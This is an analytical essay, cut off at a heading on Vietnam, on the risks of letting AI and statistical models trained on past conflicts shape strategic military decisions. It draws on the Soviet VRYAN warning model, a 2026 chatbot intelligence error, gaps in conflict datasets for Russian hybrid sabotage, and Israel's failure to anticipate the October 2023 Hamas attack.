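# Risks of delegating strategic judgement to AI models trained on past conflicts

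## What is delegated, and to what kind of model

Governments and armed forces use computer models to warn of war, predict an adversary's next move and rank possible responses. Some of these models are statistical, some apply rules written by experts, and the newest are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All of them draw in some way on a *conflict record*, the datasets, histories and reports from earlier wars. The danger is that the next conflict may not resemble those in the record, and that the people in charge may find this out only after acting on the model's advice.

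*Strategic judgement* here means deciding what an adversary intends, which outcomes matter and which risks to accept. *Delegation* means letting a model's output settle such a decision, either by rule or because nobody overrules it in practice. A *decision support system* is software that analyses information and gives assessments or ranked options to the person who formally decides.

### Prediction and judgement

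Suppose a government is worried about a neighbour that has moved troops towards the border. A model estimates a 10 per cent chance of an attack within three months. The government can mobilise its reserves or wait.

Whether a 10 per cent chance of attack justifies mobilising depends on how the leader values the possible losses. Suppose the money and work lost by mobilising count as 1, the harm from an attack on an unprepared country counts as 20, and mobilising would prevent all of that harm. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2, which is more than 1, so the leader mobilises. A leader who values what the neighbour could seize at 5 instead of 20 gets an expected loss of 0.5 from the same forecast, and waits.

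In a slightly more realistic version of the example, an attack causes a loss of 20 if the country has not mobilised and still causes a loss of 8 if it has. The neighbour may also mistake the mobilisation for preparation for an attack and strike first. If the chance of attack stays at 10 per cent, the expected loss from mobilising is 1 + 0.10 × 8 = 1.8, slightly less than the 2 from waiting. If mobilising raises the chance to 20 per cent, the expected loss is 1 + 0.20 × 8 = 2.6, and waiting is better. All these numbers are invented, and only the 10 per cent represents a model's output. People have to supply the losses, and somebody has to guess how the neighbour will react.

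*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) gave this division its standard form by splitting a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction is "the process of filling in missing information" from the available data, which covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting an invasion. Judgement is "the specification of payoffs", which are the 1, the 8 and the 20 in the earlier example. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise the value of judgement, much as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay) illustrates the difference with a weather forecast, which gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) points out that war differs from weather in one respect,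 because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, whereas governments react to one another's moves, as in the step from 10 to 20 per cent in the earlier example.

The line between prediction and strategic judgement is less clear than the definitions suggest. "How will the neighbour respond if we mobilise?" calls for a prediction, and a model could in principle estimate the answer. So does "What does the neighbour intend?", if one treats intention as missing information like any other. The definition above still counts reading intentions as strategic judgement because the evidence is so thin. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) named the decisions of individual leaders as one of two main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events with AI. Leaders can be impulsive or opportunistic, and their intentions are hard to work out even from good classified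 intelligence.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also sorted military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgement is. Logistics has plentiful data and clear goals, so machines do well. Strategy and command have neither, so people keep the advantage. They labelled the combination of a clear goal and poor data "automation risk", and a government can create it unintentionally. If ministers decide in advance to mobilise whenever the model's estimate passes 15 per cent, they have turned a difficult judgement into a defined one, but the estimate still rests on the same sparse data.

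### Delegation behind a signature

Few governments would adopt such a rule openly. Delegation more often happens while a person still signs the decision. Suppose the defence minister receives three scored options for dealing with the neighbour, with partial mobilisation ranked first. She has an hour to decide and no second estimate. The decision is formally hers, but she did not choose which options to compare or how to score them, and she cannot check the reports behind the 10 per cent. She may never see a fourth option, such as a private message to the neighbour's government.

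Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give an example from targeting in which a person chooses at every stage, but from options that software generated. Analysts ask a system for targets and get a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks how to strike it, and the system generates options, then new options when the target is about to move. Rosen and Anderson-Samways concluded that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". People also tend to over-trust automated advice (automation bias), and haste makes checking harder. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised the concern that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

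An incident from the spring of 2026 shows how far such delegation can go. CNN reported it based on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) repeated the report. An American analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Commanders treated the report as accurate. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounted that aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at it more closely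 and called the operation off.

Neither the Pentagon nor the command involved had commented officially, so the details are uncertain. If the account is right, the chatbot supplied one missing piece of information, and nobody had asked it whether to board a Chinese ship. People further up the chain then based a decision on that information without knowing where it came from. People also caught the error, which supports keeping them in the chain with enough time to check.

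### What armed forces use in 2026, and why

The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir develops. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as a platform that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. Officials told Terrill that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day, and that American forces used it to find and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Another official in the same article credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

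NATO acquired Maven in March 2025, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* listed Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting decision support systems, for work ranging from logistics to disinformation and cyber operations. The models inside these systems can change while the system's name stays the same. Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote that Maven reportedly included Anthropic's language model, Claude, and Il Foglio later reported that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. A buyer who had tested Maven with one model would have to test it again after such a change.

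There are good reasons to use such systems. No staff can read 6 million pages a day. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* that one AI tool cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15 and another cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Balakrishnan and colleagues noted that human analysts work under time pressure, misread data, misjudge its credibility, cling to a settled view of the world and sometimes do not know that a relevant source exists. A fixed statistical model at least applies the same arithmetic to every country every month, including countries that no senior analyst is watching. Balakrishnan and colleagues thought such systems were most promising for tracking signs of rising risk and setting out possible outcomes immediately after a shock, especially in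 neglected regions.

Brenner doubts that machines can replace strategic judgement, but he wants governments to adopt AI as fast as possible for the work it does well. He credits it with perfect recall and gains in speed, scale and complexity. In a longer article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), he also expects it to improve short-term political forecasting.

Still, the public evidence is mostly about targeting and office work. One of the officials in Harper's report promised better decisions as well as faster ones, but the report only gives figures for users, targets and days. These don't measure whether a decision was good or address questions like the neighbour's intentions. On that kind of question, Balakrishnan and colleagues found in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Their finding predates the current generation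 of models, so judging those models requires newer test results.

### Three kinds of model

*Statistical conflict forecasters* are built from a table with one row for each country and month over several decades. The columns hold things like recent deaths in fighting, income per head, type of government and whether a neighbouring country is at war. The last column holds what happened next, such as the number of people killed. An algorithm searches for the combination of the other columns that best reproduces the last one. Given a country's row for this month, the resulting model returns a probability of conflict or an expected number of deaths. Political scientists have long built such models, and ViEWS, a research project on forecasting violence, ran a competition between models of conflict in Africa.

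*Rule-based* or *weighted-indicator models* score warning signs instead of searching. Experts list the signs they would expect before an attack and give each a weight, perhaps 5 points for field hospitals near the border, 3 for cancelled leave and 1 for hostile speeches. Analysts enter what they observe, the program adds up the points, and a total above 8 raises the alarm. VRYAN, a Soviet computer model for warning of an American nuclear attack, used weighted indicators. Past conflicts influence such a model through the judgement of the people who choose the signs and weights. The computer scientist David Parnas recognised the weakness of this in the 1980s, when he resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his objection that programmers had to write assumptions about enemy weapons into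 the software, and that the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle.

*Large language models* learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which includes military history, memoirs, doctrine and newspapers, along with novels, recipes and computer code. Their developers then train them further to give useful answers. Lindsay counts what these models do as prediction too, in the statistical sense. But if someone asks a language model for the chance that the neighbour attacks, the "10 per cent" in its answer is generated text. Unless the model has used another tool, it has not calculated that number from a table of past wars, as a forecaster would.

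A single product can contain more than one of these, so what it learned from has to be checked for each component.

### How far the models learn only from past conflicts

Critics often say that such models are trained only on historical conflict data, which is nearly true of statistical forecasters. Some of their variables describe economies and populations rather than fighting, and their most recent data are current, but every link between the variables and the outcome comes from past cases. A weighted-indicator model may rely on its designers' reading of history instead of training in the technical sense.

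The claim, as stated, is wrong for language models. They learn from far more than conflict data, and users can give them current reports. The analyst's chatbot in the Chinese ship case, for example, had access to signals intelligence. Their training text also includes fiction and staff papers that speculate about wars nobody has fought, so it may describe tactics that no army has used. A weaker form of the criticism still matters, because people wrote that text in the past, mostly about past events whose outcomes they knew. Synthetic data, which an algorithm generates to resemble real data, does not solve this problem because, in Brenner's words, "it mimics historical data".

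Brenner's example of the danger is Cuba in 1962. American U-2 spy planes did not fly over the island for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. Brenner says a system trained only on history is inclined to this kind of error. That seems right, but the analysts who made it were human, so reliance on precedent is a reason to prefer people to machines only if someone shows that people would depart from precedent sooner and for better reasons.

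The three kinds of model need different checks. The owner of a forecaster can list the wars in its training data and look for missing ones. With weighted indicators, the user can ask who chose the weights and which war they had in mind. Outsiders can seldom list what a language model was trained on, so they have to test its answers instead, preferably on events that happened after its training ended.

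How much this matters depends on how different the next conflict is from those the model learned from. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. A forecaster that learned from invasions faces this problem when the neighbour turns to *hybrid tactics*, which combine military and non-military means, such as sabotage, cyber operations and disinformation, and are often deniable and below the level of open war. The neighbour might cut an undersea cable, spread false reports of a bank failure and pay criminals to burn down a depot. No troops cross the border, so the model's low estimate of the chance of invasion is correct but useless. *Asymmetric tactics* are a weaker side's methods of avoiding the stronger side's strengths and attacking its weak points, such as using cheap drones against fuel stores instead of sending tanks against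 tanks.

Weather and markets also drift away from the data that describe them, but an adversary can change its behaviour on purpose. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected that once a model predicts the answer to a problem well, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". A neighbour that knows which movements raise the alarm can avoid them, or repeat them every month until the alarm is no longer informative.

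## A Soviet warning model built on the Second World War

VRYAN was a computer model that the Soviet KGB used in the 1980s to judge whether the United States might soon launch a surprise nuclear attack. The name is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Military and economic specialists reportedly built it as a weighted-indicator model and appear to have set the weights themselves, so it did not use machine learning. It is still instructive because governments rarely reveal how their strategic warning models worked, whereas outsiders know VRYAN's scale, alarm level and main assumption, and much about how officers gathered the information. A modern forecaster can go wrong at any of these points.

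Most of the detail comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board's members read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The government released the report in 2015 but blacked out many passages, including many that identify sources. Much of what follows therefore rests on sources that readers cannot identify or check.

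### How the model produced a number

The KGB developed the computer model VRYAN in the mid-1970s to track what Soviet officials called the correlation of forces, the balance of military, economic and political power between the two sides. KGB officials reportedly told the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that they could no longer assess this balance without a computer model. The Politburo approved the idea, and the model went into use in 1979.

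The model held about 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know what the individual elements were, but they reportedly came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

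The software reduced all this to one rating of Soviet power, on a scale that set the combined power of the United States at 100. The specialists thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and would have a desirable margin at 70. By 1984 the rating had fallen to 45. If it fell below the critical level of 40, KGB and military leaders would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. The Politburo reportedly received results from the model once a month.

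The formula is not public, but an invented version with two elements shows how much the rating depends on the weights. Suppose the Soviet Union makes 90 per cent as much steel as the United States and has 20 per cent as much computing power. A designer who remembers the tank battles of 1943 gives steel a weight of 0.7 and computing 0.3, so the rating is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69. A designer who expects guided weapons to decide the next war swaps the weights and gets 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41. The same data put the Soviet Union one point short of the desirable margin with the older weights and one point above the critical level with the newer ones. Weights from the 1940s could have made the country look too strong or too weak, and nobody can tell which without seeing the elements.

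Because the model fixes American power at 100, the Soviet rating also falls when American power grows. If American power grows by a third while Soviet power stays the same, a rating of 60 drops to 45. The United States was carrying out a large military build-up in these years. Nobody could tell from a fall in the rating whether the Americans were arming to attack, to deter an attack or to catch up after a decade in which they thought they had fallen behind.

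### The assumption that more data could not correct

The KGB analysts who used VRYAN started from the premise that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. If one ignores the possibility of an attack from a weaker position, their reasoning amounts to a multiplication:

chance of attack = chance that the United States is superior × chance that a superior United States attacks

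The model's data helped estimate the chance that the United States was superior, but the analysts supplied the chance that a superior United States would attack. Suppose the data make it 90 per cent certain that the United States is superior. Someone who thinks a superior United States would attack half the time gets a 45 per cent chance of attack, while someone who puts that at one in a thousand gets just under 0.1 per cent. Better figures on steel or missiles can change the 90 per cent, but they can't settle the disagreement over how likely a superior United States is to attack.

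The model may even have been right about the strategic balance, although Soviet vulnerability did not mean that an attack was imminent. The Board believed that an accurate calculation would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime aims.

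The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, which was evidence of how it would act when it had superiority. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German intelligence files with commentary, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer cite a Politburo meeting in May 1983 at which the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said he doubted that the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. He added that Britain, France, West Germany and Canada opposed a first strike. Gromyko was arguing about intentions, which the analysts' premise already took for granted.

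The Soviet Union could not test the premise by waiting, either. A month without an attack at a rating of 45 was as consistent with the idea that the United States would never attack as with the idea that it would attack once its superiority became decisive. Only a period below 40 could have distinguished between these ideas, and by then the Soviet Union would have been preparing to strike first, if the claim from the blacked-out source is right.

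The war that supplied the model's elements also influenced its premise. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA's history centre, concluded that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in June 1941 influenced how Soviet leaders saw the American threat. In 1984 a senior Soviet general, Sergei Akhromeyev, reportedly compared the situation in Europe to the weeks before that attack. The memory was accurate, but it was of a single attack by a different enemy, before the nuclear age.

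### What Moscow ordered its officers to collect

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed conference of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs of such an attack. The operation was separate from the computer model, although their names are nearly the same and the Board used VRYAN for both. Andropov gave a new institute inside the KGB until November to work out what officers abroad should look for. Its staff asked for more time and did not get it, and some officers in the field blamed the haste for poorly conceived instructions.

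In an order of February 1983, the KGB said it expected 7 to 10 days to pass between a preliminary NATO decision to attack and the attack itself, during which its officers might notice consultations and preparations. They were to watch government offices, military bases and communications, as well as blood banks, church leaders and the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. By November 1984 the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators.

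Some of these signs suited an earlier kind of war. In his commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, Fischer argued that the scheme belonged to an age when states needed time to mobilise armies, and suggested that its designers had reused the lessons of 1941. Other signs, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war. The nuclear historian Nate Jones found the full catalogue more rational than the shortened list that historians had known before. For example, Soviet watchers had discovered the special aircraft from which an American president would direct a nuclear war.

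Even if every sign on a long list is sensible, some are likely to appear in peacetime for harmless reasons. Suppose each of the 292 signs has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in an ordinary fortnight. Officers should then expect to see about six signs every fortnight (292 × 0.02 = 5.84). To judge whether ten signs are alarming, they would have to know the normal number and decide which signs count most. Fischer found no indication that the KGB or its East German partner had ranked the signs or weighted them numerically, and he could not tell whether any total would have counted as a warning.

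The Board reported that none of the political officers in the KGB's London office who worked on these requests believed an attack was imminent, but they forwarded whatever matched the requests. One item was a news story about a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters singled out as especially interesting in March 1984. The same month, the office took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB reports customarily left out specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not see that this one came from the press. The 2026 intelligence about the Chinese ship became more convincing in a similar way, when an analyst put a chatbot's finding into a standard format.

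This was a feedback loop in which leaders who feared an attack asked for signs of one, the requests led to reports, and the reports increased the fear. Even harmless items from open sources ended up in the database. More data made the assessment worse because officers selected it to fit the question.

From February 1983, Moscow required offices to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. This rule could have helped by giving headquarters a record of uneventful fortnights to compare with the alarming ones. The London office often failed to send these reports, and Moscow had to keep reminding it.

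The reporting continued after the fear of a surprise attack had faded. Schaefer and colleagues published monthly summaries that run to April 1989. One from September 1987, on signs of a sudden nuclear missile attack, covered NATO's elimination of intermediate-range and tactical nuclear missiles.

### How much the model influenced Soviet leaders

The Board wrote that it was "not clear" how far VRYAN drove the Politburo's thinking. VRYAN apparently had no connection to military operational plans, and the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's results.

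The evidence that the model had some influence is circumstantial. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to them. Soviet doctrine held that whoever launched massed nuclear strikes first would gain a great advantage, so a false warning could have been very dangerous. In a 1988 estimate, American analysts thought it possible that the model's results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

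The timing is also consistent with the model having prompted the alert, but it doesn't rule out other causes. According to Fischer, who relied on a 1995 newspaper article for this point, the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to conclude that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. Andropov announced the alert a few months later. Fischer thought the KGB's assessment was a long-range forecast that the leaders treated as an emergency. But in February 1981 the United States had also begun naval and air operations close to Soviet territory, which exposed gaps in Soviet early warning and could have prompted the same alert. Fischer regarded the exact cause as unknown.

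There are also doubts about how well Soviet computing worked. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, said that Soviet plans for using computers might never be carried out. After talks in Moscow in August 1984, he also stressed the need to keep checking whether developments really amounted to a crisis.

Nobody has shown that VRYAN's rating determined a decision, so it is weak evidence that leaders delegated one to a computer. There is much stronger evidence that the wider programme distorted what intelligence officers reported, although a good deal of it comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and escaped to the West in 1985.

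### The dispute over the war scare

How frightened Soviet leaders really were is still in dispute. Much of the argument concerns Able Archer 83, an exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to delivery units, and suspended all flights except intelligence missions for a week. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, recommended against raising American readiness in response. The Board judged that this decision was fortunate, but that he had made it without knowing about the wider Soviet fears.

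American intelligence analysts disagreed for years about whether Soviet leaders really feared war. In estimates issued in May and August 1984, they stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that the talk of war was propaganda, meant largely to discredit American policies and stir up opposition to them. They pointed out that Soviet forces as a whole had not gone on alert. Between those two estimates, the CIA director argued in a memorandum to President Reagan that some Soviet measures, such as calling up reservists and switching factories from tractors to tanks, cost too much to be mere bluster. A restricted estimate in 1988 accepted the reports about VRYAN, but a more widely read one that December repeated the earlier doubts.

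The Board concluded in 1990 that the fear had been real, at least for some Soviet leaders. It criticised the 1984 estimates for their certainty, since the analysts admitted they knew little about the leadership's state of mind. It wanted future estimates to compare several scenarios. It also noticed that analysts had assumed units were not on alert when they had no information about them.

Later evidence makes the Soviet war scare look less dramatic but does not settle how serious it was. Schaefer and colleagues quote Andropov telling the East German security minister in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Andropov thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to force a checkmate, but added that he might be wrong. Fischer concluded in 1997 that the scare was genuine. After reading the East German files, he described Soviet leaders as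 nervous rather than terrified and admitted that he had given too much weight to the stark tone of the KGB cables.

The Board thought the urgency had faded by mid-1984, but the files show that in July of that year the KGB created a new division for RYAN with 300 posts, 50 of them already filled. The expansion may have been a response to fear, or the bureaucracy may have grown after the fear had passed. The monthly summaries in the collection begin only in August 1986, and Jones had found no RYAN report from November 1983, the month of Able Archer.

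## Checking what the conflict record leaves out

Outsiders never saw VRYAN's elements, but the conflict record behind a modern statistical forecaster is usually easier to inspect. Many forecasters learn from a few public datasets, whose compilers publish codebooks, the manuals that tell their staff what to record. Someone deciding how far to rely on a model can pick a few recent incidents that worried the government and check whether they would qualify for the training data under the codebook's rules.

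Three projects supply much of the data on past conflicts. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden counts deaths from organised violence. Correlates of War lists wars and lesser disputes since 1816. ACLED collects reports of political violence and protest from every country. An incident passes through several stages before it enters one of these datasets, and it can drop out at any stage.

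### How an incident becomes data

A coder first decides whether the incident counts as an event. For ACLED, a violent event is a single use of force by a group for a political end, on a particular day and at a particular place. The project also records protests and some non-violent developments. UCDP's event data are narrower. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2025) requires an organised actor, armed force and at least one death. Singer and Small also included death in their definition of war, and *The COW Typology of War* (Sarkees) quotes their view that taking human life is "the primary and dominant characteristic of war".

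Somebody also has to report the incident. UCDP's staff start each month by searching news reports for words such as "killed", "injured", "wounded" and "massacre", and a story about a severed cable may contain none of them. The staff then consult local media, aid groups and other sources, but Högbladh warns that the amount and quality of news coverage vary greatly between places and periods. ACLED uses thousands of sources in more than 75 languages, but it has covered the whole world only since 2022. When a model compares countries using these records, some of the differences it finds come from how well journalists cover each country.

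The incident must then pass a threshold. Pettersson's *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (2026) sets the minimum for UCDP's yearly list of conflicts at 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year between a government and one opponent. A conflict with at least 1,000 such deaths in a year counts as a war. Correlates of War's *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) sets the minimum for a war at 1,000 combatant deaths within twelve months. Pettersson points out that 30 deaths between June and September make a conflict, while 30 between November and February may not, if neither calendar year reaches 25. If two rebel groups each fight the same government and each set of clashes kills 20 people, the list shows no conflict. A model that uses this list to learn when conflicts begin would treat these places as peaceful.

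Coders also have to identify the people responsible. UCDP's yearly list includes only opposition groups that have announced a name, and the parties must have said that they are fighting over government or territory. Saboteurs rarely name themselves or state such an aim. ACLED accepts an "Unidentified Armed Group", but normally files it under political militias, a category that includes the armed wings of political parties. A model that sorts events by type of actor could therefore count a foreign state's hired arsonists as a local militia. Attributions can also be wrong. When explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, European officials suspected Russia. Evidence that Ukraine may have been responsible emerged only a year later, according to ACLED's *Testing the waters* (2025).

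Conflict datasets lag behind the events they record by anywhere from a week to more than a decade. ACLED publishes weekly, though it may revise a death toll months or years afterwards. UCDP issues a full dataset once a year and provisional events every month. Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers threats and uses of force short of war, ends in 2014. Even old entries can change. The same project once investigated queries about nearly 150 of its disputes and corrected 74.

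Conflict datasets leave out attacks that deterrence prevented and crises that governments settled in private. ACLED notes that the public hears of only a fraction of the risky encounters between rival militaries around the Baltic Sea. When a source does not mention deaths, ACLED's coders enter 0, so a model cannot distinguish an attack that killed nobody from one whose deaths the source left out.

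| Dataset | What it takes to get in | Period and updates |
|---|---|---|
| UCDP yearly conflicts | 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year; named parties; a stated dispute over government or territory | 1946–2025, yearly |
| UCDP events | One death; an organised actor; a link to a conflict on UCDP's lists | Since 1989, yearly, with provisional monthly releases |
| Correlates of War, wars | 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months; sustained combat between organised forces | 1816–2007 (version 4.0) |
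| Correlates of War, disputes | A threat, display or use of force by one state explicitly against another | 1816–2014 |
| ACLED events | No minimum number of deaths; unidentified actors allowed | Weekly; worldwide since 2022 |

### A sabotage campaign under three sets of rules

Since 2022, European governments have blamed Russia for a series of hybrid attacks on their territory. ACLED counted 190 incidents between January 2022 and April 2025 in which at least one credible source suspected Russian involvement. They include 59 drone flights over sensitive sites, 45 acts of sabotage, 12 cases of arson and 6 cyberattacks. Russia denies damaging cables and pipelines in the Baltic Sea. *Acts of sabotage linked to Russia surge in Europe* (Redstall, 2025) reports that the incidents have since included sabotage on Polish railways.

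The next table shows nine examples coded by the rules in the published codebooks. These codings may differ from what the projects' staff entered. The two accounts mention no deaths in any of the nine.

| Incident | ACLED | UCDP | Correlates of War |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022: blast at a Bulgarian arms depot | Remote violence, if someone set off a device | Excluded | Excluded |
| Late 2022: at least six flammable parcels sent to targets in Spain | Remote violence or strategic development, depending on the device | Excluded | Excluded |
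| August 2023: fake radio signals disrupt Polish trains | Strategic development | Excluded | Excluded |
| 7 October 2023: a ship cuts two Baltic telecoms cables and breaks a gas pipeline | Strategic development (property destruction), if deliberate | Excluded | Excluded |
| March–May 2024: arson at three warehouses and a shopping centre in four countries | Strategic development (property destruction) | Excluded | Excluded |
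| May 2024: fire at a Diehl arms factory near Berlin | Strategic development (property destruction) | Excluded | Excluded |
| July 2024: parcels explode at warehouses in Germany, Poland and the UK | Remote violence or strategic development, depending on the device | Excluded | Excluded |
| March 2025: damage to a cable serving the water supply on Gotland | Strategic development (property destruction) | Excluded | Excluded |
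| By December 2025: sabotage on Polish railways | Remote violence if explosives were used, otherwise strategic development | Excluded | Excluded |

UCDP excludes all nine because nobody died. Correlates of War's list of wars excludes them because it requires sustained combat. Its list of disputes would exclude them even if it covered years after 2014, because it requires a state to direct force explicitly at another state, which deniable sabotage is meant to avoid.

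UCDP also leaves out most of the full list. If all seven of the incidents ACLED classes as "attacks" killed someone and none of the others did, UCDP would still leave out at least 183 of the 190, or 96 per cent. Germany had 39 of the incidents. Unless some of them were fatal, a forecaster trained on deaths would give the same forecast for Germany with or without them.

ACLED records these incidents, but a model builder can still filter them out. Most of the nine examples would fall under "strategic developments", which ACLED separates from political violence and does not collect in a way that allows fair comparison between countries. Someone who wants comparable figures has good reason to exclude that category, but doing so also removes the cut cables and burnt warehouses. An audit therefore has to cover the filters as well as the dataset.

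Specialist lists include much of what the filters and thresholds remove, though their counts of Russian hybrid attacks in Europe differ. The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026) reported a count by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a Dutch think tank, which included only cases it could confidently attribute to Moscow. The article also reported that German agencies had recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone. The Associated Press documented 59 incidents in its first count, according to TVP World's *Over 50 European hybrid attacks attributed to Russia, journalists find*, and ISD's *Foreign Hybrid Threats in the EU* (2026) cites a later total of at least 145. Some of that increase may come from officials attributing older incidents to Russia, so a model could mistake progress in police work for escalation.

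*How Russia is waging a shadow war against the West* describes another source, the International Institute for Strategic Studies' open database of confirmed and suspected sabotage from 2022 to 2024. For cyber operations, a model builder could add the European Repository of Cyber Incidents or the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset, which covers operations between rival states.

### Surprise attacks and thin evidence

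A model may learn very little from an attack that uses asymmetric tactics, even if the attack meets every threshold for inclusion in a conflict dataset. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, sent thousands of fighters into Israel, where they killed about 1,200 people. The attack easily meets the inclusion rules of both UCDP and ACLED because Hamas is a named organisation that was fighting a government.

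Before October 2023, the record of Hamas's rule contained rocket fire, Israeli air strikes and small raids, but no mass ground assault from Gaza. That record covered 195 months, from July 2007 to September 2023. If the chance of an assault was the same every month, its absence over that period is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with any monthly chance from zero to about 1.5 per cent, which adds up to about 17 per cent a year at the upper end. An analyst using only this record could not have distinguished an attack that would never come from one with a one-in-six chance of coming each year, and those call for very different garrisons on the border. Assuming a constant chance also makes the record look more informative than it was, because Hamas was training and planning during those years.

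An algorithm that looks for the best overall fit to past outcomes will also favour the common case, because one unusual assault barely affects the fit when the record includes hundreds of months of rocket fire. Successful surprises are bound to be scarce, because a defender that expects the attack reinforces the border, and the attacker may then give up or fail. After a surprise works, the defender watches for that method, which gives the next attacker a reason to try something else.

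But a lack of data does not explain why Israel was unprepared. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack. The plan, about 40 pages long, described a rocket barrage, drones to disable both cameras and automatic guns, and fighters crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. Officers judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The Israeli military's inquiry, published in 2025, found that intelligence officers had wrongly assumed for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

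The officers had some grounds for doubt, since armed groups write plans they never carry out and Hamas had not tried anything like this in 16 years. A statistical model trained on those years would probably also have rated such an attack unlikely. A language model could have summarised the 40-page plan well, but somebody would still have had to decide whether Hamas was able and willing to carry it out.

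Mistaken interpretation can also create gaps in the data. The New York Times reported that Israeli signals intelligence had stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios about a year before the attack because it considered this a waste of effort. Anyone reviewing a failed warning therefore needs to find out whether evidence was missing, and why. If nothing similar had happened before, more history would not have helped. If somebody had stopped collecting the evidence, the remedy is to question the belief behind that decision. If the evidence was on file but senior officers rejected it, as with the plan, a larger dataset would have made no difference.

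### The body count in Vietnam

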